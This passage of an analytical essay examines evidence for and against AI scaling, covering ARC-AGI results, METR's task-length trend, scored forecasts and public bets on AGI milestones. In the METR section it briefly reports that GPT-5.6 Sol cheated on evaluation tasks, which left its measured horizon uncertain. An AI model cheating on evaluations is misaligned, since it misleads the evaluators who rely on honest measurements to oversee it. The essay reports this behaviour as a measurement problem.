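| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
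| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The low starting scores are less informative than they look, because ARC Prize designs each test to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A test chosen because current models fail it will start near zero whether or not the next models improve. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (March 2026) still put language models below 20 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and concluded that broad knowledge and fluid reasoning were "orthogonal challenges", although Claude Opus 4.5 had already scored nearly 40 percent by then.

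### What changed besides scale on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In the standard setup, the program that connected GPT-5.6 Sol to the games discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and eventually cut off the oldest part of the history. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarizing old history instead raised the same model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while the model wrote a sixth as much text.

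The adapted setup also made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard setup. TNW also corrected its earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, because the two scores came from different setups.

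The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's July results by saying that a standard setup allows fair comparisons. In that setup, OpenAI's best score still rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in about two months, so the models themselves improved. How much of the improvement came from scale is unknown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

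Scale was not necessary for a decent score on an early version of ARC-AGI-3. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that learned nothing in advance, but kept a map of the situations it had reached and systematically tried new actions. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 preview levels, far more than agents built on the frontier language models of the time.

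### What Chollet concludes

Chollet takes the slow progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5 as evidence that larger pretraining runs alone do not produce flexible intelligence. He credits the later gains to test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts to a new problem while working on it. In 2024 he also doubted methods based on language models more broadly, and that doubt has turned out to be wrong. His narrower claim about pretraining alone has not been refuted, but it can't be tested with the later records because the systems that set them also used other methods.

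In a post that Chollet reviewed, ARC Prize calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that it is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and the organization had already said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It had also expected that AI would keep needing more actions than people, but Astra needed fewer than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

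### What a lasting counterexample needs

A convincing counterexample would have to meet four requirements.

1. The decline or plateau must hold over several orders of magnitude of scale, in models that otherwise use the same methods. A short range may cover only the falling half of a U.
2. The metric must be able to show progress. As with the strict scoring of arithmetic, a score of zero can hide improvement, and a test that every model passes leaves no room for any.
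3. The questions must be new to the models. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that even carefully designed fixed sets of questions become vulnerable once developers' training data target them. A failure could then disappear without any gain in general ability.
4. No small fix unrelated to scale may remove the failure. If rewording the prompt or saving the model's notes is enough, the model already had much of the ability. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) accordingly evaluates the whole inference system, and not just the model.

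None of the cases meets all four.

| Case | Range of scale | Metric | New questions | No small fix | Version it touches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Scaling Prize | Wide, but six trends reversed with five times more compute | Mostly adequate, but misleading on Modus Tollens | Yes at first, but public since | No, one example changed the four remaining declines | Task |
| Image subtasks | Up to about 240 times more parameters | Adequate, but many small samples | No, standard public tests | Largely untested | Task |
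| Longer reasoning | Varies reasoning length, not model size | Adequate | Mostly | No for grades, unclear for counting | Task, for inference compute |
| ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | Wide for pretraining, but GPT-4.5's compute is secret | Strict, but scores could rise | Hidden test puzzles, though o3 trained on public ones | Yes, but new training methods raised the scores | Task, and general-intelligence if limited to pretraining |
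| ARC-AGI-3 | A few months of models of undisclosed size | Adequate | Hidden games for official scores | No, two settings tripled a score | Task |

A case that met all four conditions would still not refute most versions of the hypothesis. The new-abilities version allows a model to lose one ability while gaining others. Defenders of the unbounded general-intelligence version can always reply that a still larger model would succeed, and the case would count against the bounded version only if that version's definition of AGI includes the task.

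Memo Trap might be the best place to look for a stronger counterexample, since GPT-4 did worse on it than models trained with far less compute. Researchers could write new sayings, teach them to a single family of models by repeating them in the training data, and then ask the models to end them differently. If accuracy kept falling as training compute rose from 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ operations, even when the models had a solved example and room to reason, that would be a real counterexample to the task version.

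## The record of forecasts tied to compute or to dates

A forecast about AI can be tied to the compute a result needs, as in "A model trained with 10²⁷ operations will pass this test," or to the date it will arrive, as in "Some model will pass this test by the end of 2027." OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding scores was tied to compute. Most of the famous predictions about AI are tied to dates, which makes them easy to check but poor tests of the scaling hypothesis.

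### What a date adds to the bet

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest training run so far used 10²⁶ operations and that present methods need 10²⁷ to pass a test. If training runs grow fourfold a year, a model will pass in about 20 months. If investors lose interest and runs only double each year, it will take about 40 months. If runs grow fourfold and better algorithms also cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, it will take about 11 months. The claim about scaling is true in all three cases, but a forecast of "within two years" fails in the second.

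A forecast tied to a date therefore also depends on assumptions about investment, chips and algorithms. An error in any of these could make it fail, and its success would not be evidence for scaling alone. Errors can also cancel out. For example, the date can be right even if a task needs ten times more compute than expected, provided algorithms also improve ten times more than expected.

Gwern's 2020 essay was more accurate about scaling than about how organizations would respond to it. Gwern correctly predicted that scaling would keep working, but thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would change many organizations' research philosophies, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". A reader who trusted both predictions would have expected today's models much later than they came.

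Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts that are conditional on investment, because policymakers need to know how their choices would change the outcome. Such forecasts would also be better tests of scaling.

### Two forecasts indexed to size

Gwern tied one forecast to model size, estimating that benchmarks like WinoGrande would be solved by 10 trillion parameters. GPT-3 scored about 78 percent on WinoGrande when given examples first. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, reached 85 percent, and GPT-4 reached 87.5 percent. People score about 94 percent. These results fit the forecast well so far, but nobody can score it strictly because it doesn't specify a passing score.

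Parameter count is also a poor measure of training compute. A model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 300 billion tokens, the number used for GPT-3. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁸, almost 700 times as many.

The other forecast was far too pessimistic. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, on which their best model scored 6.9 percent. In "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", they calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40 percent if the trend in accuracy with model size continued. Google's Minerva reached 50.3 percent the next year with 540 billion parameters.

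Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on scientific and mathematical text. The model wrote out its reasoning, and Google took its most common answer from many attempts at each problem. With only one attempt per problem, it scored about 34 percent. The forecast failed mainly because methods changed. It had extrapolated a trend on the stated assumption that methods would stay the same, which makes the error easy to identify.

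### Professional forecasters and the MATH benchmark

Jacob Steinhardt, one of MATH's creators, also commissioned professional forecasters in 2021 to predict the best scores on several benchmarks by certain dates. Steinhardt's "AI Forecasting: One Year In" (2022) compares their forecasts for June 30, 2022 with the results. The forecasters had predicted 12.7 percent on MATH, about a quarter of the 50.3 percent that Minerva achieved. They had not expected a score around 50 percent until 2025.

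The forecasts were also too low on a broad test of knowledge (57 percent forecast, 67.5 percent actual), but slightly too high on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading changes to pictures (70 percent forecast, 67 percent actual). Google announced Minerva on the day of the deadline, so the error on MATH would have been much smaller if the deadline had been a day earlier.

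These misses suggest that the forecasters misjudged how fast AI was progressing. They are weaker evidence for the scaling hypothesis, because much of Minerva's gain came from extra training and the method it used to answer questions.

### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series "Situational Awareness", which called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He projected that from 2023 to the end of 2027, larger training runs would add two or three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of compute, and better algorithms would add the equivalent of one to three more. His best guess for the total was about five, within a range of three to six, which would roughly repeat the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", which meant removing obstacles to using a model's abilities, for instance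 by giving it tools or time to reason.

This forecast gives a date and the reasoning behind it, so others can check each part. If all five orders of magnitude arrive and AGI doesn't, that will be real evidence against the bounded general-intelligence version. If only three arrive, the absence of AGI will be weak evidence about what five would have done.

The essays describe a "drop-in remote worker" that could join a company like a new employee and work alone on a project for weeks. In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) gave a 65 percent chance that such a system would exist by the end of 2027, even if only inside a laboratory. No such system seems to exist yet, though the deadline is still a year away. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's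 standard for an employee.

### METR's trend in task length

The most widely used trend for dating AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works:

1. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. For some tasks it relies on estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
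3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people need.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can handle, and not how long the agent can run by itself.

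Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures as they stood in October 2026, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon, in hours | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
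| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The two horizons for Mythos Preview imply a β of about 0.8 and a success rate of about 91 percent on one-hour tasks. METR added this result in May 2026, and it was still the latest in the series in October.

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Its current fit for models released since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days. This trend is measured over release dates and doesn't isolate the effect of compute. Later models are often larger, but their developers also gave them more reinforcement learning, better data and more time to reason.

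Forecasts based on the trend have erred in both directions. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably compelling arguments that horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Ren and Khoja then gave a 90 percent chance that agents would reach 8 hours by the end of March 2027. Opus 4.6 did so about two months after they wrote, according to METR's central estimate.

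### How much the trend can bear

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because very few of its tasks are that long. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Metavert reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it dropped those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November METR update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as improving quickly and "getting harder to measure".

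The estimated doubling time has held up better than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

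A steady rate of doubling need not mean steady progress in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The early part of the trend is less impressive than it looks, and the recent part is more impressive.

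The trend also covers unusually tidy work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extended it to September 2026 using scores on other benchmarks and got an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam's central estimate from data on real work inside OpenAI was 133 times lower, about 12 minutes. The gap is a strong reason not to use the trend to predict when AI will do ordinary jobs, but it doesn't refute METR's trend, because the two estimates cover different kinds of tasks.

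### A forecaster who scored her own predictions

In December 2024, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, registered predictions for the end of 2025, which she later scored in public. She overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. The main exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A week after she registered her forecast, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on it from about 2 to 24 percent.

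Her error on revenue was larger. She predicted that the leading AI companies' annualized revenue would be about $17 billion in December 2025, and it was about $30.5 billion. The higher revenue is encouraging for the returns version of the scaling hypothesis, but revenue is not profit and can rise for reasons other than scale.

In January 2026 Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours for METR's 50 percent horizon at the end of that year, with a 60 percent chance of a value between about 15 and 40. Starting from Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours, the horizon would reach about 18 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubled every seven months, and about 42 if it doubled every 129 days.

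By March, Cotra already thought her forecast was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, and she now guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. She also doubted that METR could build new tasks fast enough to measure it. Her original forecast may therefore never be scored properly, even though it specified a quantity, a date and a range.

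Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one number, has done better so far. She predicted a top score of 169 by the end of 2026, up from 154. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September.

Cotra was too pessimistic about mathematics. She was roughly 80 percent confident that by the end of 2026 AI would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November went far beyond that level, though a mathematician guided the model.

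### Musk's two forecasts

In April 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". This was sooner than he had previously forecast, according to *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024). He based the guess on "many, many software breakthroughs" and on AI hardware growing at least tenfold every year, or perhaps every six to nine months (quoted in Marcus, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*).

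Over the 20 months to the end of 2025, the hardware would grow about 50-fold if it increased tenfold every year, but over 2,000-fold if it increased tenfold every six months. Musk did not say how much hardware the result needed, so we can't tell from the forecast's failure which assumption was wrong.

Marcus offered to bet $1 million against the forecast, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk didn't reply. Marcus later wrote that he wouldn't have taken the bet in Musk's place either, because the claim was so strong.

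On August 31, 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) again offered $1 million, again got no answer, and complained that Musk had just moved the date back by two years. That complaint is fair to Musk's record, but the new forecast isn't quite the same, since it leaves out physical work and covers every digital task. One digital task that people still do better at the end of 2027 would refute it.

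Musk's miss is one of several. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had resolved five prominent forecasts by September and counted one as correct, the prediction of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four overestimated AI progress. These results are weak evidence about forecasters in general, because the site collects the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be bold. Steinhardt's professionals, who were not competing for attention, mostly underestimated progress.

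### Forecasts that can still fail

Several current forecasts have near-term deadlines. Shane Legg, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot," November 2026). By that he roughly means a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Ege Erdil, who helped correct the Chinchilla formula, expects a longer wait. He gave forecasts in a debate that Patel published ("AI researchers debate what we should do next," November 2026).

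| Forecaster | Claim | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Firing a leading AI company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than a quarter | End of 2026 | 10% |
| Musk | AI does anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | Not stated |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 | 65% |
| Ren and Khoja | Drop-in remote worker | End of 2027 | 65% |
| Ren and Khoja | AI outperforms most human mathematicians in every area of research | End of 2028 | 40% |
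| Erdil | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 50% (median) |

Legg and Erdil could both be right, because a system might match a typical person's thinking in 2027 and still be 13 years from doing every job. Forecast dates depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor.

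If a forecast for 2027 came true, it would also be hard to attribute that to compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because AI is doing AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. If a forecast came true that way, much of the progress would have come from new algorithms.

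### Scoring a probability

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, grades forecasts that come with probabilities. For each one it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average, and lower is better. Always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. The following example is invented.

| Forecast | Happened? | Calculation | Score |
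|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | (0.90 − 1)² | 0.01 |
| 80% | Yes | (0.80 − 1)² | 0.04 |
| 65% | No | (0.65 − 0)² | 0.42 |
| 30% | No | (0.30 − 0)² | 0.09 |

The average is 0.14, a good result despite the miss. If the forecaster had said 95 percent instead of 65, the miss would have scored 0.90 and raised the average to 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50 percent. Musk's 2024 forecast can't be given a Brier score, because "probably" could mean 55 percent or 95.

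If minimal AGI has not arrived by 2028, Legg's forecast will score 0.42. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is wrong on 35 percent of the forecasts they make at 65 percent. A hypothetical skeptic might give minimal AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by then. Legg gives non-arrival a 35 percent chance and the skeptic gives it 80 percent, so non-arrival would favor the skeptic by only about 2.3 to 1. A reader who had thought the two views equally likely would still give Legg's about a 30 percent chance of being right.

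A long record is more informative than a single forecast. If a well-calibrated forecaster made ten independent forecasts at 65 percent, three or fewer would come true only about 2.6 percent of the time. But forecasts about AI are rarely independent. If investment collapsed in early 2027, nearly every optimistic forecast for the next two years could fail at once, and ten misses would be little more evidence about scaling than one.

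## Public bets and published refutation criteria

People who bet on a prediction risk money, while a forecaster who gives a probability risks only a bad score. Bettors also have to agree beforehand on what would count as losing, much as Popper wanted the criteria for refuting a theory to be set in advance. Others have published such criteria without betting on them.

### What "scaling breaks down" could mean

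After reports spread in November 2024 that new large models had fallen short of expectations, the AI researcher Leon Lang listed six different things that people might mean by "scaling breaks down":

1. Loss leaves its curve, so the gap above the floor no longer falls along a straight line on a logarithmic plot.
2. Loss stays on its curve, but performance on useful tasks stops improving.
3. Performance improves, but so slowly that developers would do better to spend the money on another approach.
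4. One of the first three happens even though developers also tried better data or data that models had generated.
5. Pretrained models, reasoning models and agents all gain too little from being larger.
6. Nothing that developers can scale up in the next two or three years succeeds well enough to justify the next computing clusters, at around $100 billion.

The first outcome would count against the loss version of the scaling hypothesis, the second against the task version, and the third and sixth against the returns version. The fourth checks an auxiliary assumption by making it harder to blame the data for a failure. The fifth is the broadest, and the large gains of reasoning models and agents since 2024 have made it hard to believe.

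A commenter ranked the six cases as evidence against the thesis that more compute and data reliably make AI better at economically important work. The commenter thought that any of the last three would falsify the thesis, and that among the first three, the third would be the strongest evidence against it and the first the weakest. This order fits the returns version better than the commenter's own thesis, because more compute still improves AI in the third case, though slowly, but not in the second.

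The sixth would not strictly falsify the thesis either, since investors might refuse to pay for reasons unrelated to the models. Heavy spending also does not prove that scaling works. Sarma and colleagues report that companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing over $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, but note that a company may spend because it fears falling behind a competitor.

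Another commenter wanted people who say "scaling works" to be equally exact. They might mean that the next model's loss will fall on the predicted curve or that the next cluster will pay for itself, and evidence for the first is not enough to support the second.

### Criteria for each side

Sarma and colleagues expect training runs that cost $10 billion or more to provide the most informative evidence about whether scaling is sufficient. They would test the resulting models on unfamiliar reasoning problems, questions about cause and effect, and long, multi-step tasks. Robust performance would support the view that present methods are enough. If performance stayed flat or brittle despite the extra compute, that would strengthen the case for new architectures.

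These criteria apply to both sides, but they don't include passing scores. If a model's success rate on long tasks rose from 30 to 55 percent, optimists could point to the gain and skeptics to the remaining failures. The criteria also need tests that can distinguish real generalization from sophisticated interpolation between training examples, which Sarma and colleagues call an unsolved problem. A laboratory that spends $10 billion on a training run will probably also use new methods, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of scale.

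In 2020, Gwern challenged anyone still certain that AGI had almost no chance of arriving within a few decades to say whether they had made written predictions of abilities like GPT-3's. Gwern also asked them, "What specific task, what specific number, would convince you otherwise?" This is a good challenge for people who are nearly certain, but someone who gives AGI a 20 percent chance can reasonably answer that no single result would be decisive and that many small ones would gradually change their estimate. Optimists, including Gwern, should answer the same question.

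### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones

In April 2022 a blog post claimed that AI had a more than 30 percent chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this estimate was far too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one of seven milestones would occur by January 1, 2026. Barnett later reviewed the milestones and found fault with nearly all of them.

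| Milestone | Barnett's later assessment |
|---|---|
| Over 80 percent on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge | The trend pointed to over 90 percent within a few years, and guessing alone gives 25 |
| A training run with over 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent | Compute was doubling every six months, which would easily be fast enough |
| Over 90 percent on the MATH benchmark without a calculator | About 80 percent of the problems were routine exercises |
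| Over 80 percent on competition problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass its checks |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Possibly easier than an expert had suggested |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed | Still a good prediction |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | Most people drive much farther than that in a lifetime |

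Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline. Nathan Helm-Burger took a version with a 2030 deadline and staked $1,500 against $500, so he had to be more than 75 percent confident of winning for the bet to be worthwhile.

In mid-2022, after Minerva scored 50 percent on MATH, Barnett put the chance of winning at about 50 percent for the 2026 bet and 25 percent for the 2030 bet. He conceded on March 16, 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. He thought he was very likely to lose, although he did not think that two milestones had already occurred. Besiroglu conceded on December 23 of that year.

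He was probably right. In mid-2025, AI models solved five of the six Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's o1 scored about 95 percent on a 500-problem sample of MATH in 2024.

### Why the bet was poor

The way the bet combined the milestones also favored the other side. Suppose that each of the seven had only a 25 percent chance of occurring by 2026, independently of the rest. The chance of at least two is then

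1 − 0.75⁷ − 7 × 0.25 × 0.75⁶ ≈ 0.56

so Barnett and Besiroglu would have been more likely to lose than to win, although each milestone by itself was unlikely. In reality the milestones were not independent, since progress in AI makes several of them more likely at once. In the extreme case where all seven occur together or not at all, the chance of losing is only 25 percent. Anyone who bets on a list therefore needs a view on how its items are correlated.

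The training-run milestone has a different flaw, which is that it measures how much developers scale up, not what they gain by doing so. If a laboratory had spent $1 billion on a disappointing model, the optimists would have been halfway to winning. The milestone's two thresholds are also far apart. Even if a dollar bought 10¹⁸ operations, $1 billion would buy only 10²⁷, a thousandth of the 10³⁰ that the other threshold requires. The terms do specify how to price a run, using the lowest rate among the main cloud providers and an adjustment for falling prices.

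Barnett initially concluded from Minerva's result that MATH was surprisingly easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. The previous best score had come from a version of GPT-2, and nobody had trained a larger model on the task. His explanation was testable because it implied that models would take longer to do well on harder tests. But when a commenter offered a second bet with a replacement for MATH, Barnett declined because he knew of no other good dataset and felt he had been too careless the first time.

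### What the takers did and didn't show

Some readers objected that the bet did not contradict the post it was answering. Suppose someone gave dangerous AI within seven years a 30 percent chance and was sure that it would bring at least two milestones by 2026. An even bet would be worthwhile only if they also saw at least a 29 percent chance of two milestones if dangerous AI did not arrive, since 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.29 is about 0.50. For the 2030 bet at three to one, that chance would have to be at least 64 percent. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so a believer in short timelines should find them much more likely than AGI itself. That is reasonable, but it means a refusal to bet was weak evidence against the original claim.

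People who expect a catastrophe also have little reason to lock up money until 2030, when it may be worthless to them. Commenters suggested a solution that the economist Bryan Caplan had used in a bet about the end of the world. The person who doubts the catastrophe pays at the start, and the other repays a larger sum if the world still exists at the deadline.

Barnett, who lost the bet, moved his median date for AI radically transforming human life from about 2070 to 2047, but he still saw a large gap between doing well on benchmarks and changing the economy. If a system close to AGI would find the bet's milestones easy, failing to reach them is strong evidence that AGI is not close, but reaching them is only weak evidence that it is. One reader's claim that the loss should have made Barnett accept short timelines was therefore too strong.

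Another potential taker wanted the bet voided if the major laboratories deliberately slowed down. A commenter asked whether OpenAI had already slowed down by spending months evaluating GPT-4 before its release. Nobody had a clear answer, which is a good reason to agree on what counts as a deliberate slowdown before making a bet with such a clause.

### The 2022 offer to Musk

In May 2022 Musk tweeted that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, an open letter, called Musk's record of predicting dates "spotty". He and Ernest Davis drew up five tasks, of which AI would have to do at least three:

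- watch a film and explain the characters, their conflicts and their motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond its literal text
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without just joining existing libraries together
- turn any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

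The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other supporters raised the pool to $500,000. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reports that the writer Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on the website of the Long Now Foundation, which he cofounded. Musk did not reply, and he has since made other forecasts with specific dates.

The offer partly answers Gwern's challenge because it gives specific tasks, but it uses "reliably" and "competent" instead of numerical thresholds. Musk would also have had a good chance of winning. In early 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would come before 2030, in a question linked from *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

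### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024, agreed to bet against Marcus. On December 30, 2024, they set out ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or invented details.
2. Read new novels and answer questions about them as well as an ordinary reader could.
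3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, up to the standard of *The New York Times*, without made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs that cite only real cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert.
7. Write books that deserve a Pulitzer Prize, both fiction and nonfiction.
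8. Write screenplays that deserve an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries that shift a paradigm and deserve a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The AI must do tasks 7 to 9 with little or no human involvement. Four of the tasks come from the offer to Musk. Marcus and Brundage left out cooking and other physical work so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics.

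Marcus staked $2,000 and Brundage $20,000, with the loser's stake going to a charity the winner chooses. Both men promised to donate their own amount whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. The odds are therefore a less reliable guide to Brundage's confidence than they would be in an ordinary bet, where he would need to be more than 91 percent confident to accept those stakes (20,000 / 22,000). According to a note in the terms, readers should not infer Marcus's confidence from the odds at all.

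A panel that both men accept will judge the results. The judges can consult anyone, take months to decide, and count a task as done if AI could do it at a modest cost, even if nobody has tried. The suggested limit is $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of work per task. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

Early in January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. The same community thought Marcus would probably have lost on the 2022 terms, so the difference comes largely from the new tasks and the higher pass mark. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks. Three of the tasks are to produce a prizewinning book, a prizewinning screenplay and a Nobel-level discovery, so AI must do at least one of these for him to win. A commenter pointed out that very few people could do any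 of them, so they seem to demand more than AGI.

The mathematics task became more exact after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The judges will pick 20 papers from different fields whose proofs rely mainly on results already in formal libraries, and the AI must get all 20 right. A system that succeeds on 95 percent of such papers would pass only about 36 percent of the time, and one that succeeds on 99 percent would pass about 82 percent of the time.

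### How the tasks look in December 2026

Marcus's forecasts have been consistent. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025* (2025), Marcus was highly confident that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and would not have been shocked if none were reliably solved. According to Haberler's *New York Üniversitesi profesörü Gary Marcus, 2027'de AGI'ye ulaşılamayacağını söyledi* (2026), he told a technology summit in Dubai in December 2026 that AGI would not arrive in 2027. He and Brundage had agreed that doing eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence, so he presumably still expects to win their bet.

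AI has made the most progress on the tasks with checkable answers. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3's small games, in the adapted setup, suggests that the video game task is within reach, although commercial games are longer and more varied. In August, the company Axiom Math used AI to formalize a proof about gaps between prime numbers, reportedly the hardest proof yet formalized with AI's help. One success with a famous theorem is still a weaker result than 20 out of 20 on papers that the judges choose.

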